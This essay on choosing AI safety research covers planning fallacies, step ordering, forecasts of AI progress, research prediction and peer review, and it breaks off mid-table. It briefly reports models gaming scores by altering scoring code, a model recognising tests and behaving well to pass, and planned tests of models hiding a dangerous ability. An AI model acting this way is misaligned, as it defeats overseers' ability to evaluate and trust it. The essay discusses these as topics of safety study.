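People tend to overestimate a plan's chance of working when they judge it as a whole instead of stage by stage. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same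 suspension would occur. The second outcome includes the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

Two other questions gave similar results:

| Outcome | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47%, after an invasion of Poland |
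| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1%, after an earthquake in California |

Each participant saw only one version of a question, so none of them gave contradictory answers. Someone reading a detailed scenario likewise sees only that version, so she can't compare it with a plainer one to see how the details affected her judgement.

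The effect seems to come from the causal links between parts of the story. In another experiment, 58 per cent of the students thought that a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When the question was about two unrelated men, one having had a heart attack and the other being over 55, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Each step of a research plan is supposed to lead to the next, so a well-written plan has the same kind of causal links that misled the students.

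Tversky and Kahneman also point out that a plan usually succeeds through one series of likely steps but can fail in many ways, each unlikely. People who judge a plan by imagining how it will unfold therefore find success easier to picture than failure. But the experiments don't measure how much a strategist would overrate an eight-step plan. The researchers chose questions that would bring out the error, and the forecasters were estimating events with a chance of less than 1 per cent.

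Political experts can make a related mistake when they divide an outcome into several possibilities. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) describes an experiment in which experts considered how the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might have ended in violence. Those who considered different kinds of violence separately, such as fighting confined to the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it, gave violence a higher total probability than those who considered it as a single outcome.

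A planner who describes ten ways a plan could succeed will therefore probably become more confident in it, while a critic who describes ten ways it could fail will become less confident. A strategist should describe both in equal detail and check that her estimates of the chances of success and failure add up to 100 per cent.

A researcher can also think in numbers of cases instead of percentages, which helped with the question about heart attacks. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65 per cent of participants gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many out of 100 men, 25 per cent made this mistake, and 11 per cent did if they first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

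The strategist could imagine 100 teams starting on her plan, estimate how many would complete the first step, and then estimate how many of those would complete the next. This helps her avoid Silver's mistake, because at each step she considers only the teams that have succeeded so far.

### Solving puzzles without trial moves

Raymond Arnold, who defends planning, used the puzzle game Baba Is You to test how well people plan. Players push words around to change the rules of each level, and normally learn by trial and error. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes how Arnold told participants to write a complete solution before making any move. They gave each step a probability and tried to get the whole plan right the first time.

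Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise in separate sessions. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70 per cent chance. All three were wrong. They each repeated this twice with new assumptions, and all nine predictions were wrong. Their estimates stayed at about 70 per cent, except that one participant lowered one to 60 per cent.

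If the nine predictions had been independent and each had really had a 70 per cent chance of coming true, all nine would fail about once in 50,000 attempts. The predictions weren't independent, because each researcher made three of them, but the researchers were clearly overconfident.

A later group included more experienced and more pessimistic people, and Arnold thinks it did better overall. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given himself or herself a suitably low chance of success. A third gave himself about a 50 per cent chance on each of three attempts and failed every time. He had expected surprises, but not the ones he got, and was left unsure whether he believed in long-term planning at all.

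The exercise is an informal demonstration with a handful of people and no comparison group. Arnold points out that puzzles are more counterintuitive than most of reality, but also that they are designed to be solvable and that players can clearly tell when they have succeeded. Participants also couldn't experiment, as most researchers can. The exercise is a good reason for researchers to make trial moves when they can, but it doesn't give them much reason to stop planning.

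The first three researchers arrived at 70 per cent because they needed an assumption to be true and so came to regard it as probable. Yudkowsky has complained that people who make plans for AI do the same, reasoning that everyone is doomed if an assumption is false, so they may as well accept it. It can make sense to work on a plan that needs an unlikely assumption if nothing else could help when the assumption is false. But the assumption is still unlikely, and a plan that needs three independent assumptions, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true, has less than a 3 per cent chance of working. Arnold is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if those were wrong.

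### Galaxy brain resistance

The longer an argument is, the more chances its author has to choose a convenient step. In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) uses the title phrase to mean how difficult it is to abuse a style of reasoning to justify something a person had already decided for other reasons. "Galaxy brain" is internet slang for reasoning so elaborate that it reaches a foolish conclusion. Buterin compares the idea to falsifiability in science, since a style of reasoning that can justify any conclusion doesn't support one over another.

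Suppose a safety researcher wants a well-paid job at a company that is racing to build more capable AI. She reasons that she will gain influence there, that her influence will make the company more careful, that the company will stay ahead of its rivals, that its lead will let it set standards, and that the rivals will follow them. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five hold. But if she gives each step 95 per cent instead, the result is 77 per cent. If a friend refutes one step, she can replace it with another that also supports taking the job. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't prevent her from choosing both the steps and the numbers to suit herself.

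Buterin recommends holding firm principles that override clever arguments, and avoiding incentives that would distort one's reasoning. He advises people who want to work on AI safety not to join a company that is speeding up progress on the most capable fully autonomous AI. A researcher can apply this rule without estimating five probabilities, and the rule is hard to bend.

The rule will sometimes be wrong, since some researcher might have made such a company more careful. It also doesn't help her choose among the permitted projects. And length alone doesn't make an argument wrong. The case for developing ways to verify an AI treaty also takes several steps, each open to criticism. She could check her reasoning by asking whether the same kind of argument would have supported the opposite choice, and by showing the argument to someone with no stake in the answer.

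### Several routes to the same goal

Adding routes that don't depend on the same conditions can make a plan more likely to work. If three independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). If the three routes always succeed or fail together, the chance is 30 per cent.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose all three routes need companies to cooperate, which has a 60 per cent chance of happening. If the companies do cooperate, each route has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 53 per cent. Adding more routes of this kind can't raise that chance above 60 per cent. To do better, the strategist needs a route that works without the companies' cooperation, or a way to make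 cooperation more likely.

The breadth-first post recommends plans in which one action depends on condition A, a second works even if A is false but depends on B, and a third works even if both are false but depends on C. The writer would also like this breadth within each part of the plan, but thinks it matters most at the start, where the branches account for the most probability. Drawing the branches makes it easier to see which paths need the fewest conditions and where the biggest gaps are. Companies could publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and governments could require them to have different plans for different speeds of AI progress.

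One reader of the post proposed an inexpensive extra route, in which people would write large numbers of stories about well-behaved AI systems in the hope that models trained on them would behave well too. The reader didn't expect a large effect, but saw no way it would interfere with other work. If this route had a 2 per cent chance of success and was independent of three routes that together had a 66 per cent chance, it would add about 0.7 percentage points, which is worth having if the stories cost very little to produce.

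Extra routes help less when the same people must work on all of them. If the team of five has a 50 per cent chance of success when it works on one route, but only a 20 per cent chance on each when it works on three, splitting its effort gives it at most a 49 per cent chance that at least one route succeeds.

Some parts of a plan also need every step to succeed, however many routes lead to them. Another reader imagined a chain in which people align one AI, which helps align a more capable one, and so on. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding given that the earlier ones did, the chance that ten steps all succeed is only about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 90 per cent. In a chain like this, making every step more reliable matters more than adding alternatives at the start.

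### Testing the doubtful step first

Even when a project needs every step to succeed, the team can order the steps to reveal failure sooner. Suppose it is building a deception detector. Getting the detector to run on a company's largest model would take six months, with a 90 per cent chance of success. Testing whether it catches a small model that someone has secretly trained to deceive would take one month, with a 40 per cent chance of success. The team can do these steps in either order and will drop the project if either fails.

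Suppose a team's plan depends on two steps, a one-month test with a 40 per cent chance of success and a six-month step with a 90 per cent chance. If the team does the one-month test first, it needs the other six months only 40 per cent of the time, so the expected time is 1 + 0.4 × 6, or 3.4 months. In the other order, the expected time is 6 + 0.9 × 1, or 6.9 months. The chance that both steps succeed is 36 per cent either way.

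The general rule takes only a little algebra. Let *t* be the time a step takes and *p* its chance of success. Doing step 1 first is quicker on average if

*t*₁ + *p*₁*t*₂ < *t*₂ + *p*₂*t*₁,

which rearranges to

(1 − *p*₁)/*t*₁ > (1 − *p*₂)/*t*₂.

The team should therefore start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time. In the example, the rate is 0.6 a month for the test and about 0.017 a month for the work on the large model. The rule also holds for longer projects with independent steps. Swapping two neighbouring steps does not change the expected time spent on any other step, so the team can keep swapping neighbours until the steps run from the highest rate to the lowest.

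For this reason, Steinhardt (2018) advises in *Research as a stochastic decision process* starting with the tasks that give the most information per unit of time. Previously, he tended to start with the easy parts, then reach a hard part that forced him to abandon the whole plan. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting the method, and then finished a project every four months on average. He says other changes also helped, and this is only one person's experience.

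Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* explains why doing the riskiest step first is not always best. Suppose one step takes twelve months and has a 30 per cent chance of success, while another takes one month and has an 80 per cent chance. If work stops when a step fails, starting with the risky step takes 12.3 months on average, and starting with the short one takes 10.6.

A team that fails may want to start again with a new idea. *Optimal Bureaucracy* describes a version of this problem where any failure sends the project back to the start, as when engineers need several reviewers to approve a design. If every new detector had the same 36 per cent chance of success, the team would need about 2.8 attempts on average. These would take 9.4 months if the team always did the quick test first and 19.2 months if it did the long step first.

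The rule can't put all of Google's conditions in order, because nobody can yet test whether an AI short of superintelligence could solve alignment. But researchers can already test part of condition 4 by training a model to hide a dangerous ability and giving the model to evaluators who don't know what the ability is. If the evaluators failed to find it, Google would learn within months that it needed better tests or a plan that relied less on tests.

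The simple rule also assumes that each step clearly succeeds or fails, but research often continues without either. Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026) study projects in which a lack of success only gradually lowers people's confidence that a component is feasible. They point out that in these projects it is no longer obvious which component to try first, how long to try it, or whether to switch to another before giving up on the project.

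Suppose a step has a 50 per cent chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in any month. After six months without success, the chance that it is possible has fallen to 21 per cent, and after a year to about 6 per cent. The step never clearly fails on any particular day, so the team should decide in advance how low that chance can fall before it moves on.

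## How well anyone predicts which research will matter

Every way of choosing research depends on estimates of what is likely. A team that starts out thinking a step is 50 per cent likely to be possible, and drops it when the estimate falls to 6 per cent, needs some reason for the original estimate. People who plan back from scenarios have to predict how AI will develop, and people who follow local rules have to predict which experiments will teach them something. Even a funder who divides her money among projects based on different assumptions has to judge which assumptions are reasonable enough to cover.

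Strategists try to predict how quickly AI will progress, whether a research idea will work, and whether the result will matter. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. A forecaster who knew how capable AI models would be in 2028 might still not know which of two deception detectors would work better on them. Researchers have collected a fair amount of evidence about how well people predict AI progress, less about how well they predict whether ideas will work, and very little about how well they predict which results will matter, which is what strategists most need to predict.

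### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

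One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the experts had predicted about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. A model that could solve 14 per cent of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The result alone is therefore weaker evidence than the gap between 14 and 33 per cent suggests.

But forecasters had made the same mistake before. In 2022 the Institute held a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

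| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical member's, but no more accurate than the trend formula.

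The pattern continued in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long a human expert takes to do it. On 20 April the figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so 84 per cent of the expected rise had happened in 18 days.

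In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in late October, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

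Forecasters usually do well by starting with how often something has happened in the past and adjusting slightly for the present. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that this may work worse for AI than reasoning from one big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models. Some experts think the failed AI forecasts may not need a special explanation. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who misjudged the overall pace would miss on many tests at once, and ten failed forecasts might be little more evidence than one.

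Some people have forecast AI progress quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. They were slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent against 80.9) and too low on Cybench, a set of computer security problems (62 per cent against 82). They did worst on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised $16 billion when the real figure was $30.4 billion. Most of them came to the survey through the AI Digest, a site that follows AI closely, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They may be better informed than the Institute's panel, or their general optimism may have happened to match AI's progress in 2025.

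By contrast, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, although in July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the real pace from 65 to about 75 per cent of the predicted one. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest, and that the gap is growing. Naam and Todd can both be right. Test designers choose problems that a computer can mark, so experts could underestimate test scores while other people overestimate what those scores mean for laboratory work.

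The strategist mainly wants to know about the longer run, where forecasts are much less stable. Sarma and colleagues note that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, although a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do their jobs. Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A single median date also hides both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in forecasts on the Institute's panel to each.

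People's recent forecasting record gives little guidance about whose views of the distant future to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The team of five therefore can't settle its value of *p* by asking whoever forecast best last year.

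Even a perfect forecast of AI progress wouldn't settle which research the team should do. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can know an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening without knowing whether a particular action would change that chance. Forecasters' past errors can still help the team set deadlines. They have most often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so a project that must finish before models reach some ability should probably allow less time than the median expert would.

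### Which of two ideas will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested the second kind of prediction. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's refusals. They described each method without its results and asked which of the two had won on more tests, out of at least three.

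For the comparison with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language and AI. They assigned five to each of five topics, such as reasoning or alignment, and two thirds of the researchers had published on their topic. Together the researchers judged 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. The majority vote of each topic's five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about as often as random guessing would be.

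Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers for relevant evidence. It was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs (64.4 per cent). Random guessing would do that well about one time in 25. On the full set of 1,585 pairs it scored 77 per cent. Each pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it couldn't simply have memorised the answer.

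The experts' result doesn't prove that experts can't judge research ideas. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and their own system did 13 points worse on them than on the whole set. With so few pairs, experts whose votes are right 60 per cent of the time in the long run could quite easily have scored 48.9 per cent by chance. A strategist planning three years of work would also take longer than nine minutes, and could look at early results, talk to the people proposing a project and ask what they would do if it failed.

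Taking a majority vote doesn't improve accuracy if each member of the group is right only half the time. If five people are each right 55 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 59 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues reached 60 per cent by using only the best expert on each topic, but they chose those experts after seeing who had scored best on the same pairs, whereas a funder would have to identify them beforehand.

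The AI systems faced a stricter test than the people did. Wen and colleagues gave a model each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted the answer as wrong if the model chose a different idea the second time. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 per cent. They describe untrained models, which scored around 50 per cent, as no better than random guessing. That is a fair description of how reliable those models were, but they must have had some ability to tell which ideas worked.

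Wen and colleagues then tested whether the trained system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of losing ideas didn't mislead it, but it slightly favoured longer, more complicated ideas. They also tried it on 35 unpublished ideas, some written by an AI, that researchers had carried out for another study, and it was right 63.6 per cent of the time. This is the most useful figure for a strategist, because published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach with much smaller models.

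Suppose a team can try only one of two ideas, and the better one would yield 10 units of progress and the other 4. Choosing at random yields 7 units on average, choosing with 64 per cent accuracy yields 7.8, and always choosing correctly yields 10. The gain from 7 to 7.8 is real and takes almost no effort, but if the team can test both ideas in a fortnight, it should do that instead.

The unpublished ideas came from research by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, who studied how judgements of an idea change once it is carried out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas from either human experts or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Reviewers in an earlier study had found the AI's ideas more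 novel than the human ones. Once the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including excitement and effectiveness, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

Reviewers had evidently rewarded something in the written proposals that didn't hold up when the experiments were run. Funders also read written proposals, and they could guard against this problem by paying for a month of work on several ideas before deciding on the larger grants.

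### How far reviewers agree

If experts could reliably recognise good research, two groups of them should choose mostly the same papers. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested this in 2014. They sent 166 submissions to two committees, neither of which knew the other's decisions. The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26 per cent. Each accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the papers, so each rejected more than half of those the other accepted.

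Agreement on 74 per cent of papers is only 9 percentage points above chance. Two committees that each accepted 22.5 per cent of papers at random would agree on 65 per cent of them, mostly because both would reject most papers. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and agreement was 75.8 per cent, according to Wen and colleagues.

They compare this with their own experts, who matched the majority view on their topic 75.1 per cent of the time. Chance agreement is high here too, because each expert's vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 per cent of the time.

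Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had organised the 2014 experiment, followed up on the papers seven years later. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they report that reviewers' scores for the accepted papers had no correlation with how often those papers were later cited. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher-scored papers tended to receive more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

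A strategist can use reviewers to remove the weakest proposals, but she should put little trust in small differences between the scores of the rest. Choosing among those by lottery, as Krakovna suggested for grants, would lose little if funding reviewers resemble conference reviewers. Citations are an imperfect measure for a safety strategist, though, because researchers can notice and cite a paper that makes nobody safer.

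### Checking old lists against the present

Very few people have recorded which safety research they expected to be important and then waited long enough for anyone to check. The best-known early list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. It uses a cleaning robot to explain five problems:

- The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects).
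- It might hide the mess instead of cleaning it up (reward hacking, or earning a good score without doing the task).
- People might be unable to check everything it does (scalable oversight).
- It might try mopping an electrical socket to see what happens (safe exploration).
- Habits learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

Two of these, reward hacking and oversight, look like very good choices today. METR reported in 2025 that leading models, asked to improve a program, sometimes altered the code that measured their score or copied the expected answer. This is reward hacking in almost exactly the 2016 sense. Oversight has become central because companies now ask AI systems to do work that people can't easily check. Safe exploration has been less prominent under that name, partly because language models learned so much from text instead of by trial and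 error in the world. None of the five headings covers a model that recognises a test and behaves well to pass it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Andrew Critch took a greater risk of being wrong. He and Krueger had declined to rank their 29 research directions, but later in 2020 he scored ten existing areas out of ten for how much they would help to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. By neglect he meant a lack of technical progress relative to what was needed, whatever the amount of publicity. The last two columns below multiply his scores together, which he didn't do himself:

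| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 | Product, 2020 | Product, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

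Computational social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents. On these figures, someone choosing a field in 2020 would have ranked interpretability well above social choice, but would have reversed the order if they were thinking ahead to 2030. Someone who ranks directions by how neglected they are today may choose a field that will be crowded by the time their work is finished.

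Critch was right that interpretability would attract a lot of work. He also forecast that it would make most of the progress it needed by 2030, which now looks optimistic because Google DeepMind's team no longer prioritizes sparse autoencoders. His score for preference learning is harder to assess, even knowing what happened. Preference learning became the basis for training chatbots, so it was clearly important, but Critch scored it on whether it would prevent a catastrophe, and people still dispute whether it made AI safer or mainly more capable.

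His reasoning is easier to check. He thought technical research helps most by showing that a demand on AI companies is feasible before governments make it. A company can call a demand impossible if a method for meeting it is ten years away, but that's harder if the method already exists. So somebody could look back in 2030 and see whether any law or company rule had come to require what researchers in each area had made possible.

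The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began a new set of research directions in 2017, the year Krakovna praised its older theoretical research, and kept most of the details private. At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that the new effort had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI later shifted its focus to policy and to explaining the dangers of AI to the public.

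Organisations seldom admit failure so plainly, which makes MIRI's account valuable. People who knew the work intimately took three years to reach their verdict, which is as long as the team of five has funding for. But MIRI didn't publish most of the work, so outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were wrong, the researchers needed more time, or the leaders lost heart for other reasons. The failure also doesn't mean that the 2017 decision was bad.

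### Hindsight and selection

People who look back at old lists of research problems already know how things turned out, and they tend to read that knowledge into them. "Distributional shift", for example, covers so many failures that almost any future would have included some of them. Judging a prediction fairly would require agreeing beforehand on what would count as a miss.

The lists that people still read are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose that five of twenty possible research topics will turn out to matter. Someone who picks five topics at random has about a 7 per cent chance of getting at least three right. If ten people do this, there is a 53 per cent chance that at least one of them gets three or more right. Everyone would remember that person's list, even though it involved no foresight. To find out whether *Concrete Problems* reflected skill, one would have to collect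 the other lists from around 2016, including those nobody now cites.

A topic can also become prominent because it was on a list, if the people who wrote the list later hire researchers and choose projects. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, and Olah helped to found it. *Concrete Problems* might therefore have predicted what the field would study without predicting what would reduce the danger. Nobody can compare the results with what would have happened if researchers had spent those years on other problems.

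Current surveys of priorities will have the same problem. In *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities* (2025), Joe O'Brien, Jeremy Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists how important and tractable 105 research areas were. The areas rated highly included tests of whether AI would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and tests for deception. This supports the evaluation row in the team's table. But there were about twice as many areas as specialists, so a small gap between two areas' ratings may only reflect who happened to answer.

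Even strong agreement among those specialists would mainly show what the field believes in 2025. Specialists read the same papers and attend the same meetings, so their errors are probably correlated, as forecasters' errors about AI progress were. A funder can use the survey to see which areas her colleagues think are worth money and which they have overlooked, but she can't use it to check whether they are right, which nobody will know for years.

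### What exploration added in structural biology

If people predict research outcomes badly, they can try many things and see what happens. *Exploit or Explore?* (Zhuo, 2022) estimates how much this was worth in laboratories that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins between 2000 and 2015, under a $1.3 billion programme of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each protein was a separate project, and each attempt to find its shape was a trial. The records cover 335,553 projects and 961,260 trials, of which 98 per cent failed.

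The laboratories had to choose between proteins that looked promising and proteins they knew little about. Zhuo found that a simple formula, known as an upper confidence bound, described their choices well. In outline it is

index = expected result + *c* × uncertainty,

where *c* is how much weight a laboratory gives to learning. Each laboratory works on the projects with the highest index.

Suppose a laboratory has tried one protein many times and expects 3 per cent of further trials to succeed, with an uncertainty of 0.5 points. It expects only 2 per cent from an unfamiliar protein, but with an uncertainty of 2 points. Each protein's score is its expected success rate plus *c* times the uncertainty. If *c* is 1, the familiar protein scores 3.5 and the unfamiliar one 4, so the laboratory tries the unfamiliar one. If further trials leave the estimate at 2 per cent and cut the uncertainty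 to 1 point, the unfamiliar protein's score drops to 3 and the laboratory goes back to the familiar one. If *c* were 0, the laboratory would never have tried the unfamiliar protein.

Zhuo analysed the four largest laboratories in detail and found that all of them explored. Across the whole programme, 71 per cent of projects got a single trial and fewer than 4 per cent got more than ten. Zhuo used the fitted model to simulate the laboratories always choosing what looked best at the time. In the simulation, they produced 51 per cent fewer protein structures and received 57 per cent fewer citations, because they missed many easy successes among the proteins they had never tried.

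These percentages come from a simulation, not from laboratories that stopped exploring. The model's predictions came within 10 per cent of each laboratory's real output, which is a good reason to take the percentages seriously. But the laboratories could improve their next guess using clear, repeated feedback from hundreds of thousands of past trials. Safety researchers often lack such feedback, and a team that tries six ideas in three years learns far less from each failure.

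The programme also shows how exploration can succeed at the wrong goal. At first the NIH mainly rewarded laboratories for the number and novelty of the structures they solved. By 2008 biologists were complaining that the laboratories neglected proteins that mattered for medicine, and from 2009 the NIH gave medical importance more weight. The laboratories had learned from hundreds of thousands of trials which proteins they could solve, but they needed people outside to tell them which were worth solving.

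### Scoring bets on research

Funders could learn how good their judgement is by writing down predictions before they award grants. For each proposal, several people would estimate the probability that the project will produce a stated result by a stated date, and separately the probability that somebody outside the project will use it. For the deception detector, the result might be catching nine out of ten models that another team has secretly trained to deceive. Use might mean that, within four years, at least one leading company runs the detector on a model before releasing it.

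A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, which for a single event is

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Someone who says 70 per cent, and is right to, averages 0.21. The difference is small, so a funder needs many predictions before she can distinguish judgement from luck. If she wants to tell a person who picks the better of two projects 60 per cent of the time from someone who is guessing, she needs roughly 150 comparisons, by the usual statistical standards. At twenty a year, that would take more than seven years. Several funders could pool their records and get there in two.

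She would also have to follow the proposals she turned down. If every project she funds does fairly well, she still can't tell whether the rejected ones would have done just as well. Funding a few of the rejected proposals at random would give her a comparison, though it would mean supporting some work she doesn't believe in.

AI systems could supply many of the forecasts cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best ones now do about as well as superforecasters on a general set of questions. Choosing research requires answering a harder kind of question, about what difference a project would make. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse when asked what would follow if some other event occurred, and that experts still thought them weaker than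 superforecasters at this. The Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI can predict the effect of a single change, since researchers can reload a saved position, alter one thing and play on, which they can't do with the real history of AI.

Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal test of long-range prediction, in which researchers remove everything an AI knows about recent events and ask it to forecast them. Someone could try this on safety research by taking a model trained only on text from before 2017, showing it the proposals of that time, and asking which would matter by 2026. The test would take weeks instead of a decade. People would still have to decide which proposals did matter, and they still disagree about preference learning.

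## Whether safety research speeds up AI capability

People still disagree about preference learning partly because it made AI systems both better behaved and easier to sell. Anyone who favours research that helps safety more than capability has to foresee such side effects. In the race model, a project that brought safety forward by six months gained only four months overall, because it also brought the danger forward by two. Those numbers were invented, and real ones are very hard to estimate.

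### How the side effects arise

A training method that makes a model follow instructions can also make it better at almost everything people ask of it. A well-behaved model is easier to sell, and the revenue pays for larger models. Critch gave research on robustness to unfamiliar conditions a low score partly because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy AI sooner. Researchers who work out how a model computes its answers may show engineers how to design a better one. Someone who learns to train large models on a safety team can also take that skill to another job.

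Safety research can also slow AI progress. An evaluation team may find a dangerous ability and persuade a company to delay a release. Monitoring takes computing power and staff that the company could have used for new products. As Critch argued, companies also find it harder to resist a rule requiring a safeguard once that safeguard works.

The same safety result can speed up or delay a release. For example, a reliable deception detector may bring a release forward, as in Wei Dai's argument about legible problems, or it may expose a fault that delays one.

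### The *Safetywashing* study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines whether safety tests measure anything that capability tests don't. The paper uses its title to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They gathered 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of ability, such as school mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of the twelve scores that varied most across the models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

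Next, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They did the same with estimates of the computing power that went into training. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour:

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power |
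|---|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.80 |
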